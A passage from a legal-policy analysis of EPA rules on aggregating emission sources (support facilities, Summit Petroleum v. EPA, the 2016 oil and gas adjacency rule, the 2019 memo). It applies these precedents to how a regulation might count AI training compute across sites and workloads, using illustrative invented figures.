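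Suppose the plant could emit 200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the data center's diesel backup generators could emit 80. (For an emergency generator, EPA suggests assuming 500 hours of operation a year unless the facts support another figure.) The plant uses engines and simple-cycle turbines, which raise no steam, so it falls under the 250-ton PSD threshold and not the 100-ton threshold for listed industries. At 200 tons it needs a Title V permit in any case. Whether it needs a PSD permit depends on the grouping:

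| Who controls the two | Without the support rule | With the support rule |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Two sources, 200 and 80 tons, no PSD permit | One source, 280 tons, PSD permit |
| Separate companies, not under common control | Two sources, no PSD permit | Two sources, no PSD permit |

EPA's old letters are inconsistent on whether supplying electricity counts as support. In the Great Salt Lake letter, Richard Long, an EPA air official in Denver, wrote that regulators had never grouped separate operations together because one supplied the other with power. Fifteen months later, Long signed a letter about the Coors brewery and the TriGen power plant, in which EPA said their different industry codes were "not relevant" because the power plant supported the brewery and took its classification. The letters are easier to reconcile in context, since Long's earlier remark came in a passage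 about pipelines and power lines hundreds of miles long, while TriGen served a particular customer. A power plant that supplies only the data center next door looks much more like TriGen.

The July memorandum does not settle the question. It concerns the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions from power plants. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA excuses data centers from acid rain regs* that EPA now considers plants outside the program if they sell no power to the grid. Parr Brown's law firm summary, *EPA Clarifies Acid Rain Program Applicability for Islanded Power Generation Facilities*, notes that the memorandum does not address other Clean Air Act programs. EPA's web page for data center developers does not link to any of the letters on support facilities.

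Some states' rules are clearer. The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's definition covers activities with the same two-digit code "or that support the major industrial group", so a dedicated power plant would meet the industry criterion under the regulation itself. Activists in Covington, Georgia, made a similar argument without relying on the codes. S&P Global reported in 2026 that they had urged state regulators not to split a data center's 37 diesel backup generators and 33 gas generators between two minor permits, since all of them serve one facility.

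If regulators follow the TriGen letter, a dedicated plant will seldom count as a separate source from its data center just because the two have different industrial codes. A developer who wants two sources would do better to put the plant under a different owner, as in EPA's example.

### Sorting computing work into classes

SIC codes would be of little use to a compute rule because Major Group 73 covers AI training, web hosting and payroll processing, but also advertising agencies and pest control. A rule would need its own classes, and could base them on the chips themselves, the operator's stated purpose for the chips, or the work the chips do.

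Chip type is the easiest criterion to check, because inspectors can count chips and a chip's design does not change after installation. But the same chip can often train a model, answer users' questions or simulate the weather, so chip type shows only what a site could do. Declared use takes even less work to collect, since the operator states a purpose when it registers the site, but the regulator then has to trust the statement or find a way to test it. Workload class sorts jobs into training, serving users and non-AI computing. It comes closest to what a rule on large training runs is meant to cover, but it requires records that only the operator or the customer may have.

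The rule would also have to decide how broad each class should be, much as EPA chose between two-digit and three-digit SIC codes. Suppose a developer has 60,000 H100-equivalents training a model and 55,000 serving users, and the threshold is 100,000. If all AI work is one class, the total is 115,000 and the rule applies. If training and serving are separate classes, neither reaches the threshold. The broad class would cover companies that only run chatbots, while the narrow one would miss work that contributes to training but looks like another activity.

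### A site that makes training data

Suppose a developer trains a model at a site with 70,000 H100-equivalents. At a second site, 50,000 more run an older model that writes practice problems and worked solutions, and the new model trains on them. The second site is running a finished model, which is also what a site does when it serves users. Under narrow classes and no support rule, the regulator counts only the 70,000. With a support rule, the second site takes the class of the training run it serves, and the total is 120,000. At the chip speed and running time of the earlier examples, the number of operations rises from 7 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, which crosses a threshold of 10^26. (These figures are invented, like the others.)

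Share of output is harder to apply here than to steam or slag. A customer who buys steam uses it up, but a developer can train on a data set and also sell copies of it, so all of the second site's output could go to both the training run and outside customers. Chip time is a better measure, at least when the site makes different data for different users. If 55 percent of the site's chip time goes to the run, a half-or-more rule counts all 50,000 of its H100-equivalents, and the total is again 120,000. A rule that counted only the share used for the run would add 27,500, for a total of 97,500, just below the threshold. The proportional count is fairer to a site with other customers, but it gives a developer more reason to shift a few percent of the work on paper.

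Timing also makes a support rule harder to apply to computing. The pump station had to run while the plant was making salt, but a developer can generate data a year before training starts. The rule would need a look-back period and a test for whether someone generated the data for that particular training run. Otherwise, a developer that trained on old chatbot conversations might have to count all the computing that produced them.

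The word "assist" would also need limits. Slag processing assisted LTV even though none of its output went into the steel. By the same reasoning, computing used to test a model for dangerous abilities assists in producing the model. Counting it would give developers a reason to test less. A rule could avoid this by counting only work whose results go into the model. That rule would count the practice problems but not the tests, unless the developer also trained on the test results.

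### Chips that change jobs overnight

The main weakness of any classification based on use is that an operator can move chips from serving users to training within hours by changing the software. Turning a steelworks into a paper mill would require rebuilding it and probably new permits, so air regulators can classify a factory once and expect the classification to hold for years. In Oregon, the code on a permit is an administrative label, not a condition of the permit.

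This makes primary activity a poor guide. Suppose a site with 120,000 H100-equivalents serves users for sixteen hours a day and trains a model for the other eight. Its primary activity is serving users, so a regulator that classified it on that basis would never count it as a training site. Yet at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per H100-equivalent, the site performs about 1.4 × 10^24 training operations a day, and the training run passes 10^26 operations on the 73rd day.

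A threshold on training operations can apply to each job, which avoids having to classify the whole site. A training run at night counts in full, whatever the chips do by day. This fits the purpose of such a rule better than classifying the site, but the regulator would need accurate records of each job.

A capacity threshold depends on what a site could run, so there is no specific job to classify. The safest approach is to go by chip type and assume that any suitable chip could be used for training. That would include many sites that only serve users, but an operator could accept an enforceable cap on training hours in return for a lower count, as air law allows when calculating potential to emit. With a cap of 500 hours a year, the figure EPA assumes for emergency generators, the site in the example could perform at most 8.6 × 10^25 training operations a year, which is below 10^26. The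 cap would have to account for joint workloads, because two such sites sharing one run could reach 1.7 × 10^26 in the same 500 hours.

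## Summit Petroleum v. EPA: near each other or working together

The wells and processing plant in *Summit Petroleum* had the same owner and the same two-digit industrial code, so the outcome depended only on whether they stood on adjacent properties. EPA decided that they did because the wells and plant worked together. In August 2012 the Sixth Circuit disagreed, two to one, and held that sites are adjacent only if they are physically near each other. By then EPA had been treating linked sites as adjacent for more than thirty years, sometimes even when they were far apart.

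### How linked sites became adjacent

The practice began shortly before the 1980 rule was final. Shell ran an oil refinery in two sections 1.8 miles apart. Twenty pipelines carried half-finished products back and forth, and neither section made finished products by itself. In *Shell Oil Company Wilmington Complex Specification of “Source”* (1980), an EPA memorandum written that May, the enforcement official Edward Reich admitted that EPA had not worked out how to judge adjacency. Reich thought the two sections would count as adjacent under any test EPA might choose, and cited the pipelines and the sections' joint operation.

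A year later, two General Motors plants in Lansing, Michigan, raised the same issue. One made car bodies and the other, about 4,500 feet away, put them on frames. Trucks carried the bodies. A railroad spur that served only these two plants carried raw materials, and GM planned to use it for unpainted parts. EPA's Chicago office pointed out that elsewhere in Michigan the same two steps took place in one plant or in two plants joined by a conveyor. Reich (1981), in *PSD Definition of Source*, agreed that the "unique set-up" made the Lansing plants adjacent.

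GM and Shell each wanted to be treated as a single source. GM planned to move all its painting to one of its plants, and within a single source the emissions it cut at one plant could offset those it added at the other. The area failed an air standard, so this would work only if EPA extended the PSD definition of a source to such areas, as it had proposed. In the Shell memorandum, Reich warned that the decision would still bind the company later, when it might prefer to be two sources. EPA would add up future emissions increases at both sections unless their management and physical links changed drastically.

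Later letters extended the reasoning to much longer distances. The Sixth Circuit collected them in its opinion:

| Year | Sites | Distance (miles) | Link | EPA's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Two sections of a Shell refinery | 1.8 | Twenty pipelines | One source |
| 1981 | Two General Motors plants | About 1 | Dedicated railroad | One source |
| 1996 | Anheuser-Busch brewery and a landfarm, which treats waste by spreading it on soil | 6 | Landfarm integral to the brewery | One source |
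| 1997 | Great Salt Lake Minerals plant and pump station | 21.5 | Dedicated channel | One source |
| 1998 | Two Acme Steel sites, with a lake, landfills and a highway between them | 3.7 | Interdependent operations with a history as one source | One source |
| 1999 | American Soda mine and processing plant | 35 to 40 | Pipeline | Distance alone does not rule out one source |
| 1999 | Two Williams gasoline terminals | 0.9 | None | Separate sources |
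| 2010 | Facilities in Minnesota | 3 | Daily transport of materials | One source |

Distance does not explain these results. EPA was willing to combine a mine with a plant at least 35 miles away, yet it kept two terminals separate that had the same owner and were less than a mile apart, because their operations were unrelated. EPA therefore used function both to join distant sites and, in the case of the terminals, to separate close ones. The second use had much the same effect as the extra criterion that EPA rejected in 1980 would have had.

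Little precedent supported the longer distances. EPA's Denver office told Utah in the Great Salt Lake letter that the only written national guidance it had found was the General Motors memorandum, which concerned plants one mile apart. The office also mentioned a copper mine and a processing plant in Utah that the state already counted as one source because a pipeline connected them. It concluded from these examples that distance mattered far less than the support one operation gave the other.

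By 2001 EPA had three questions for such cases, which it used in advice about an Alaskan oil platform and its onshore plant. It asked whether the sites' locations allowed them to work as one, whether people and materials routinely moved between them, and whether each carried out part of a single production process. None of these questions was about how many miles apart the sites were.

### A gas plant just under the threshold

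Summit Petroleum produced natural gas around Rosebush, Michigan. The gas was "sour", meaning it contained hydrogen sulfide, which Summit removed at a "sweetening" plant. About 100 wells, spread over roughly 43 square miles, fed the plant. The nearest well was 500 feet from the plant and the farthest was eight miles away. Summit also had flares, which burned off waste gas to relieve pressure on the equipment. The closest flare was half a mile from the plant and the rest were more than a mile away.

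Summit owned the wells and the underground pipelines but not the land between the sites. No well site shared a boundary with the plant or with another well site. But the wells and the plant worked closely together, since every well sent its sour gas only to this plant and the plant took sour gas from nowhere else.

The plant's potential to emit was just under 100 tons a year, the Title V threshold. According to the Sixth Circuit, adding the sulfur dioxide from any one well would bring the total above 100. With invented figures of 98 tons for the plant and 3 tons for each well, the total is 101 tons with one well and 398 with all hundred. Summit would need a Title V permit in either case unless it accepted an enforceable limit that kept the total below 100 tons. To meet that limit, it would have to cut two tons if only one well counted and almost 300 if they all did.

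Companies in this industry care a great deal about the result. Bumpers and Williams, two lawyers at Baker Botts, explain that an operator whose sites count separately can often build under a simple permit that only requires notice to the regulator. A major source may wait years for its NSR permit, and under Title V it must report its own violations and certify each year that it complied with all other requirements.

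### Two memoranda and one determination

In January 2005 Summit and Michigan's environmental agency asked EPA whether the plant and wells were a major source. Summit argued that the wells were too far from the plant and stood on separate tracts under separate leases. EPA took 27 months to send its first reply and changed its policy while Summit waited.

The change came in a January 2007 memorandum on oil and gas sites by William Wehrum, then acting head of EPA's air office. Wehrum called proximity "the most informative factor" for the industry. He wrote that asking whether sites depended on each other would draw EPA into the fine-grained analysis it had tried to avoid in 1980. Regulators should instead start with each surface site and add others only if they were under common control and close by, for instance across a highway or a city block away. Bumpers and Williams describe the memorandum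 as setting a quarter-mile limit, but the passages the Sixth Circuit quotes give only examples.

EPA's reply to Summit that April reflected both approaches. EPA believed the wells and gas plant together fitted the common-sense notion of a single plant, because the wells supplied the gas, but under Wehrum's memorandum it also had to consider how near they were to each other. It asked Summit for a map and a process diagram. Summit sent both a year later and pointed out that its sites were much farther apart than a city block.

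In 2009, under the Obama administration, EPA told Summit that it generally based its adjacency decisions on how facilities worked together "rather than simply on the physical distance" between them. On September 8 it declared the wells and plant a single source, giving no reasons except a reference to its earlier letters. Wehrum's memorandum was still in force that day, but Gina McCarthy, the new head of the air office, withdrew it two weeks later. She told EPA's regional offices to go back to the three criteria and decide case by case, though she accepted that proximity might sometimes be the overwhelming factor.

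Summit went to court in November 2009, and the two sides paused the case so that Summit could submit more information. In October 2010, EPA reached the same conclusion in its final letter, this time giving reasons. It said that it had never set a distance at which sites stopped being adjacent, that the plant, wells and flares worked together as a unit to make one product, and that Summit had not shown that they were not "truly interdependent". EPA in effect presumed that linked sites were one source and left the company to prove otherwise.

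### What "adjacent" can mean

Courts at the time deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text was ambiguous. Judge Suhrheinrich, writing for the Sixth Circuit majority, therefore first asked whether "adjacent" was ambiguous. Dictionaries define the word as close to, lying near or next to, and the court found none that mentions a working relationship.

EPA accepted the definitions of "adjacent" but thought them incomplete, because nobody can call a distance short without knowing the context. For example, a mile is close for someone driving but far for someone throwing a softball. The majority agreed that scale matters, since two houses can be adjacent in a neighborhood and two states can be adjacent in a country. It rejected the argument that purpose matters too, because whether two sites can do something together doesn't change the distance between them.

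Judge Moore, dissenting, thought the majority was wrong to describe EPA as claiming that linked sites were adjacent at any distance. EPA still had to decide whether the sites were close enough, and it needed a way to do so because there was no fixed limit. If two sites are close enough to run one process together, and do nothing else, that is a reason to think they are close enough to be adjacent. Moore also pointed out that EPA had looked at distance in Summit's case. It had asked for the map, and its final letter noted that a dozen or more wells seemed to lie within a mile of the plant.

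Moore's version of the test is easier to defend than the one EPA had been using. If a pipeline lets a mine and a plant work together over 40 miles, then "near enough to run one process" rules out very little. A regulator with a map also learns nothing more about distance from the working relationship between two sites. That relationship can only help decide how much distance the rule should allow, which dictionary definitions don't specify. The majority didn't specify it either, and sent EPA back to apply the plain meaning of "adjacent", a word that the majority itself said has no fixed distance.

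Moore also argued from the text that Summit's sites were physically connected. She described each well as a stop along a single line of pipe, next to the stops before and after it. The gas fields also extended underground beyond the individual parcels, though EPA had not relied on that. The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry group that supported Summit in court, argued that pipelines connect nearly every facility in the industry to others, so a test based on connection could combine sites "literally across the country". Moore could reply that Summit's pipelines were dedicated to this one operation. That distinction would exclude most of the national network, but not the mine 35 miles from its plant.

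### Wetlands and old errors

The majority's main legal authority was *Rapanos v. United States*, a 2006 Supreme Court case about water pollution. The Army Corps of Engineers had claimed power over wetlands "adjacent" to certain waters, including a parcel 11 to 20 miles from the nearest navigable water. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. According to its leading opinion, "adjacent" might be ambiguous in the abstract, but it was not ambiguous between "physically abutting and merely nearby". The Sixth Circuit quoted this sentence but replaced both terms, so that it contrasted physical proximity with functional relation.

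Moore objected that only a plurality of the justices had joined that opinion, and that they were explaining how the Court had used "adjacent" in one earlier case. That case concerned where water ends and land begins, a problem that arises only for wetlands that touch the water. She took this to show that the meaning of "adjacent" depends on why someone is asking, and wrote that the majority "mistakes the sea for the air" by applying a meaning from water law to the Clean Air Act.

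The dissent has the stronger argument about *Rapanos*. In the air regulation, "adjacent" cannot mean touching, because "contiguous" already covers that. *Rapanos* does support the general idea that an agency cannot stretch the word without limit, but the majority's dictionary argument would be about as strong without it.

EPA also asked for extra deference because it had read the word this way for so long. The majority found that EPA had "rarely, if ever" treated physical proximity as essential, but refused because "a longstanding error is still an error". Moore agreed that long use cannot justify a reading that conflicts with the text. But she saw no conflict here, so she thought EPA's long practice should count in its favor. She also thought it meant that Summit could not claim to be surprised.

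### The test EPA rejected in 1980

The Sixth Circuit majority added that EPA would have lost even if "adjacent" were ambiguous, because in 1980 the agency had declined to add functional interrelation to its criteria. The majority reasoned that EPA would have had no reason to consider adding this criterion if "adjacent" already covered functional relationships. It also read the 1980 decision as ruling out any use of functional interrelation, whether as a separate criterion or as part of another.

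Moore answered that EPA had only declined to make function a requirement in every case and industry, which left it free to consider function where relevant. As evidence, she cited the General Motors memorandum, in which EPA had used function less than a year after the rule came out. She added that it made sense to ask about a separate requirement, since sites can be adjacent without being related.

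The Shell memorandum would have given the dissent stronger support. In it, three months before the final rule, EPA treated pipelines and joint operation as reasons to call two sites adjacent, and Reich recorded that the agency's lawyers agreed. This counts against the majority's view that EPA understood adjacency in purely geographical terms when it adopted the regulation. The majority cited the memorandum as an example of EPA's long practice but did not consider what its date implied.

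Still, the majority had a good point about notice. Companies could read in the Federal Register that EPA considered function too subjective to use, while the Shell decision was in an internal memorandum. EPA's reason for rejecting function also applies when the agency treats function as part of "adjacent," because judging how closely two sites work together is no more predictable under that term.

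The majority and Moore also read the 2007 and 2009 memoranda differently. The majority thought both favored Summit, because Wehrum had stressed proximity and McCarthy had told regulators to apply the criteria as written. Moore noted that Wehrum had relied on policy reasons rather than the meaning of "adjacent." His description of proximity as the most informative factor also implied that there were others. Her reading of Wehrum seems right, but the majority's reading of McCarthy is unconvincing. McCarthy withdrew the earlier memorandum because it emphasized distance, so she can hardly have meant to make distance the only factor.

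### Twenty-five conference calls

Summit's own experience impressed the majority more than any of API's other arguments. The Sixth Circuit counted nearly five years between the request and EPA's decision, at least 25 conference calls and "a small mountain of paper". To the majority this was the burdensome analysis that EPA had predicted in 1980. (Five years is roughly the time to the September 2009 decision. EPA's final letter came five years and nine months after the request.)

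Moore blamed the delay on ordinary bureaucracy, and the dates mostly support her. EPA had concluded by its first reply, in April 2007, that the sites were interrelated. It asked for a map because Wehrum's memorandum had made distance important, and Summit took a year to send one. Then EPA changed its policy again. The delay shows how a changing test can slow a decision, but it is weak evidence about whether function takes longer to judge than distance.

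Moore thought a test of distance alone would have been more work for EPA. The agency would have had to look at the distance from each well to the plant and between the wells, and decide each time whether it was too far. She put this at more than a hundred decisions. With exactly 100 wells, there would be 100 distances to the plant and another 4,950 between pairs of wells. A computer could measure all of them from a map in moments, but deciding how far is too far takes judgment. A fixed limit would remove most of that work. Moore's objection is therefore strong against the test the majority left EPA with, which had no limit, but weak against distance tests in general.

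API also warned that findings based on function would soon be out of date, because producers keep adding and removing wells. A distance test has the same difficulty with new wells, but the distance between existing wells doesn't change, while a functional relationship can end when a company reroutes a pipe.

Moore's last argument was that the ruling let the oil and gas industry "gerrymander its way out of Title V regulation". A company could space its wells far enough apart that none were adjacent, and make sure that someone else owned the land in between so that none were contiguous. The majority did not answer this directly. API had argued that producers often have little control over where their equipment goes, which suggests that spacing wells to avoid a permit would be hard. Letting others own strips of land between sites would be easier, and Summit already did not own the land between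 its sites.

### Which arguments depend on the wording

Much of the majority's reasoning would not apply to a regulation with different wording. The dictionaries and *Rapanos* matter only because the regulation uses the word "adjacent". Deference was at issue because EPA was interpreting an old rule instead of writing a new one, and the argument from 1980 depends on EPA's own record. The Sixth Circuit faulted EPA for adding up sites because they work together without first amending its regulation through public notice and comment. It did not hold that regulators may never add up sites on that basis. When EPA wrote a definition for oil and gas in 2016, it included shared equipment along with proximity. A compute rule that expressly counted all the chips in a joint workload would not depend on the meaning of "adjacent".

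API's argument about pipelines would also matter for any rule that adds sites together. Data centers are connected through the internet even more thoroughly than gas sites are through pipes, so a rule that combined all connected sites would combine nearly every data center. The rule would have to require a narrower connection, such as a link that serves only those sites or a job that they run together.

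API's point about change is also stronger for computing. Summit's wells might feed the same plant for years, but the training run in the earlier examples lasts 29 days, after which its sites may have no further connection. A regulator that took nearly five years to decide whether to treat them as one site, as EPA did in the *Summit* case, would be far too late. The rule would have to require the developer to declare the joint workload, or use a test that a regulator can apply in days.

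Moore's worry about evasion also applies to compute sites, and it counts against a rule based on distance. A gas producer has to drill where the gas is, but a developer has more choice about where to put its compute. The developer with three landlords, for instance, could pick sites a hundred miles apart, and a rule that added up only nearby sites would then never count its 120,000 H100-equivalents together.

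Moore's confidence about judging function may carry over to only some compute sites. She thought no subjective judgment was necessary in Summit because every well served one plant and the plant served no other wells. Function would have been harder to judge if a third of the wells had sold half their gas elsewhere, and EPA was considering cases across all industries when it rejected the test in 1980. A developer that uses three whole sites for a single training run resembles Summit, but one that uses spare chips at twenty sites for a few hours a night would require the kind of analysis EPA wanted to avoid.

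### Back to EPA

The Sixth Circuit vacated EPA's decision and told the agency to decide again based only on physical nearness. On October 29, 2012, the full court declined to rehear the case, according to Mondaq's *Evolution of Source Determination for Certain Emission Units*. In January 2025, EPA's index of past source determinations marked the October 2010 letter as vacated and listed no later decision about Summit. EPA cautions that the index may be incomplete, so a later decision may exist.

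Moore noted that EPA could still reach the same result if it relied on considerations the majority allowed. One well was only 500 feet from the plant, which might have been close enough even under Wehrum's memorandum. Since any single well would take the total above 100 tons, EPA could have found a major source without deciding anything about the wells eight miles away.

A finding on that basis would have burdened Summit much less, because it could have avoided the permit with a small enforceable cut. In the invented figures above, the total would have been 134 tons if EPA had also counted eleven more wells within a mile. Each extra well would have made the permit harder to avoid, and the majority had not told EPA at what distance to stop counting.

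## Rules and rulings on adjacency since 2012

The *Summit* ruling bound EPA only in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Over the next seven years EPA tried to confine the ruling to those states, wrote a fixed distance into its rules for oil and gas sites, and then gave up the functional reading of "adjacent" for all other industries too.

### One test in four states, another elsewhere

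In December 2012, two months after the Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the Summit case, EPA told its regional offices to stop considering functional interrelation in the circuit's four states but to keep considering it everywhere else (Page, 2012, *Applicability of the Summit Decision to EPA Title V and NSR Source Determinations*). Within months, EPA cited this memorandum to explain why the Sixth Circuit's test did not apply to oil wells on a reservation in North Dakota.

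The National Environmental Development Association's Clean Air Project, an association of manufacturers and oil, gas and mining companies, challenged the memorandum in the D.C. Circuit. Its members outside the four states still had to go through EPA's analysis of how their sites worked together, while competitors inside did not. EPA argued that the memorandum had changed nothing for these members. The court found that the association could still sue because the memorandum put them at a competitive disadvantage.

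In *National Environmental Development Association's Clean Air Project v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Edwards (2014) struck down the memorandum without deciding what "adjacent" means. EPA's own regulations committed it to applying the Act uniformly across its regions and correcting any inconsistencies, with no exception for those created by courts. EPA objected that it would then have to follow whichever court ruled first. Judge Edwards answered that EPA could have asked the Supreme Court to review *Summit*, which it never did, or could change its uniformity regulations. He added that EPA might also be able to rewrite the source definition so that regulators aggregated sites based on whether they worked together instead of whether they were "adjacent".

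EPA changed the uniformity regulations, which since August 2016 have required it to apply a court ruling nationwide only if the ruling comes from the Supreme Court, or from the D.C. Circuit in a challenge to a nationally applicable rule or action. The association sued again, joined by the American Petroleum Institute, and lost. Edwards and Silberman (2018) explained in a second *National Environmental Development Association's Clean Air Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* that conflicting rulings are inevitable because the Act sends challenges to local decisions to regional courts. If EPA had to change its policy everywhere after one loss, the first regional court to disagree with it would set national policy.

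Judge Silberman added that EPA could have avoided the dispute. The Act lets the agency declare that a local decision rests on a determination of nationwide scope, and any challenge then goes to the D.C. Circuit. EPA made no such declaration about Summit's wells, although its reading of "adjacent" applied nationwide.

After the 2018 ruling, EPA's uniformity regulations no longer prevented it from using the functional reading outside the Sixth Circuit. EPA abandoned that reading in 2019.

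### Eight compressor stations in Pennsylvania

A federal court in Pennsylvania, outside the Sixth Circuit, had meanwhile faced the same question. Ultra Resources ran eight stations that compressed gas from its wells, each under a simple general permit from Pennsylvania. An environmental group, Citizens for Pennsylvania's Future, argued that the eight were a single source, which would have needed an NSR permit because together they could emit more than 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. With the engines Ultra had installed, the stations' individual limits add up to about 135 tons.

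The closest two stations were 0.78 miles apart and the farthest two were 4.43 miles apart. The group listed the distances around a ring of stations, each between 0.86 and 1.69 miles from the next. Under Pennsylvania's guidance for oil and gas sites, regulators were to treat properties within a quarter mile as adjacent and judge longer distances case by case. But they were not to "daisy-chain" sites, which means joining A to C because each is near B, even though A and C are far apart.

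In February 2015, Judge Mariani ruled for Ultra in *Citizens for Pennsylvania's Future v. Ultra Resources, Inc.* The judge found *Summit* persuasive, though not binding, and held that the stations were too far apart to be adjacent. Their combined emissions would pass 100 tons only if at least five stations were counted together, including the two that were 4.43 miles apart.

That count depended on a second engine that Ultra had permission to install at its Button station but never did. If the judge had used the permitted figure for Button, four stations would have totaled 102.7 tons, and no two of them are more than about 2.6 miles apart. The outcome would probably have been the same, since even 2.6 miles is ten times the state's quarter mile. But the distance a court has to consider can depend on how it counts emissions.

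Mariani then found that the group would lose even if function counted. If one station stopped, the others could keep running. Three pairs did work together, with one station sending gas to the other, but none of these pairs could emit more than 56 tons. Mariani declined to hold that function could never matter, because states may define a source more strictly than EPA does, and Pennsylvania's guidance allowed regulators to consider whether sites depended on each other.

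The National Law Review took Mariani's remark about function to mean that citizen groups outside the Sixth Circuit could still argue for aggregation on that basis. They can, but the opinion gives them little support, because Mariani also wrote that the plain meaning of "adjacent" should control, and the remark did not affect the result.

### A quarter mile and a shared tank

EPA's decisions before 2015 show why the oil and gas industry wanted a clearer test. In 2009 EPA combined two Alcoa aluminum smelters 3.4 miles apart, because they shared materials and staff and Alcoa said it would run them as one plant. But it refused to combine BP's gas wells in the San Juan Basin with two BP compressor stations. Gas from those wells could flow to other stations, the two stations took gas from other companies, and the wells could keep producing if either station shut down. Both decisions reasonably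 apply a functional test, but BP could not have predicted its result from the locations of its wells and stations alone.

In September 2015 EPA proposed two definitions of "adjacent" for onshore oil and gas production. Its preferred option would have combined all equipment within a quarter mile if it met the other two criteria. The alternative would also have let regulators add more distant equipment that had an "exclusive" functional relationship with the rest.

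EPA adopted neither proposal. Several states that already used a quarter mile told EPA that it had misunderstood them. They treated that distance as an outer limit, and within it they still asked whether the equipment formed a plant rather than combining everything. Industry groups uniformly opposed the functional alternative, and some states agreed with them that it would be subjective and slow.

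The final rule, which EPA issued in June 2016, combines the two ideas. Equipment on the same surface site, such as a well pad, counts together. Equipment on separate surface sites counts together only if the sites are within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment for processing or storing oil or gas, such as a storage tank, separator, dehydrator or pollution control device. A shared pipeline alone is not enough, so two wells on separate sites that feed the same pipe remain separate sources. This answers the industry's argument in *Summit* that a test based on connection could join sites across the country.

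EPA considered other distances, and commenters suggested anything from 44 feet to a mile. Some proposed a city block but disagreed about its length. EPA kept the quarter mile because states already used it and it was a common spacing for wells. A square with quarter-mile sides covers 40 acres, a familiar size for a lease.

The rule, as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *EPA Finalizes Source Determination Rule for Oil and Gas Sector* (2016), measures distance "from the center of the equipment on the surface site". Several states preferred to measure from the property boundary, which they thought mattered more for air quality. EPA sided with companies, which preferred the center because oil and gas sites often have no fence and their boundaries can be hard to find. The choice matters little for a small well pad but would matter a great deal for large sites. Two sites that are each half a mile wide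 and stand side by side have centers half a mile apart.

EPA rejected daisy chains and gave an example with four sites under one owner:

- Site A has storage tanks. Site B, less than a quarter mile away, sends its waste water to them, so A and B are one source.
- Site C is within a quarter mile of B but not of A. It shares nothing with B, so it is a separate source. It would stay separate even if it used A's tanks, because it is too far from A.
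- Site D is within a quarter mile of A and uses A's tanks, so it joins A and B, even though it is more than a quarter mile from B.

A source can therefore extend a quarter mile in every direction from a hub, so B and D could be almost half a mile apart. The example leaves out a harder case, in which C shares a separator on site B. C would then be tied to B, and B to A, which looks very much like the chain EPA wanted to prevent. EPA acknowledged that the rule would not eliminate every case-by-case decision.

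The rule applies only to decisions made since August 2, 2016, so it did not reopen Summit's case. Had it applied, it would clearly have grouped the nearest well with the plant that processed its gas and excluded the closest flare, half a mile away, and the wells miles away. Summit could then probably have avoided the permit with a small cut in emissions.

Some commenters warned that companies would space their wells more than a quarter mile apart to avoid aggregation. EPA thought this unlikely because the location of the gas, state rules on well spacing and the landowner's terms usually decide where a well goes. It also expected little extra pollution, since other federal standards apply to most new oil and gas equipment whether or not the source is major. Both answers depend on conditions in the oil and gas industry. An owner who can build almost anywhere has more freedom to choose a distance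 that avoids aggregation.

States with approved programs may adopt the new definition but do not have to. EPA wanted them to be able to respond to local air problems, and cited local agencies in California that have long treated oil and gas operations on contiguous leases as single sources. States that run EPA's program on its behalf must use the new definition, at least until EPA approves a program of their own.

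### Nearness alone for other industries

For all other industries, EPA changed its interpretation without changing the regulation. In the November 2019 memorandum, Idsal wrote that EPA would from then on treat properties that do not touch as adjacent only if they are "nearby, side-by-side, or neighboring". Properties separated by a road or other right of way can still be adjacent, but a working relationship cannot make distant properties adjacent.

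The memorandum sets no fixed distance, because what counts as near may vary with the industry. It also leaves out the shared-equipment condition, which EPA had needed for oil and gas because unrelated wells often stand within a quarter mile of each other, and a test of nearness alone would have combined too many of them. Idsal thought this problem was unlikely in most other industries.

Like the *Summit* majority, EPA relied largely on the dictionary meaning of "adjacent" and the burden of judging function. Idsal also presented the change as a return to EPA's original view, writing that the agency gave no indication in 1980 that function would bear on adjacency. The Shell refinery memorandum of May 1980 contradicts this. The argument that the old test was hard to apply is stronger, and it does not depend on what EPA believed in 1980.

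The memorandum does not bind state, local and tribal agencies with approved programs, so they can still consider function. EPA expects agencies that issue permits on its behalf to follow it. Idsal advised against reopening old decisions just because the interpretation had changed, especially if an owner had benefited from being a single source, for example by offsetting an emissions increase at one site with a cut at another. Such an owner should not be able to split the two sites and escape the requirements that came with treating them as one.

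The National Tribal Air Association (NTAA) had objected to the September 2018 draft. In *What Is the Draft Guidance on Interpreting "Adjacent" for Source Determinants?*, NTAA warned that companies could structure their projects to avoid major-source permits and the pollution controls that NSR requires. It also complained that EPA had not consulted tribes, although an executive order required it to.

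EPA's final memorandum only partly addresses the first objection. It warns about circumvention only in its advice on owners who want to split an existing source, and it does not discuss new projects that owners design as two sources from the start. NTAA gave no examples of such projects, so its fact sheet does not show how common they would be. But the reasoning is sound, because if only distance counts, an owner can turn one operation into two sources by moving its halves apart, even if they still work together. The effect on tribes could also be greater than on states. A state with an approved program can still consider function when deciding adjacency, while EPA issues the permits itself on much tribal land and would apply its own interpretation there.

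The memorandum is still in effect in late 2026. EPA lists it as permitting guidance on its web page for data center developers, which was updated on October 1. The only upcoming action listed there is the proposal on early construction. EPA's *"Adjacent" Guidance*, a summary page from November 2025, likewise describes nearness as the only basis for deciding adjacency outside oil and gas.

### Could EPA bring function back?

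Idsal wrote in a footnote that outside the Sixth Circuit EPA does not consider its new interpretation the only reasonable one, because how near is "near" depends on context. She did not call the old, functional reading unlawful. A future administration could therefore try to revive it with another memorandum or by changing the regulation, though two Supreme Court decisions have made both routes riskier.

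*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) concerns the first route. Under the older standard, as Edwards described it in 2014, a court gave an agency's reading of its own regulation controlling weight unless the reading was plainly wrong or inconsistent with the text. *Kisor* kept this deference but limited it. A judge must first use all the ordinary tools of interpretation and find the regulation still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, reflect its considered judgment, and not take regulated companies by surprise.

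A new memorandum adopting a functional reading of "adjacent" could fail at the first step of the deference test, as EPA's reading did in *Summit*, where the majority found the word unambiguous. Another court might instead agree with Judge Moore's dissent, but EPA would then have to explain its changes of position in 2007, 2009 and 2019, which make it harder to claim a settled and considered view. Without deference, EPA could win only by persuading the judges that its reading was the best one.

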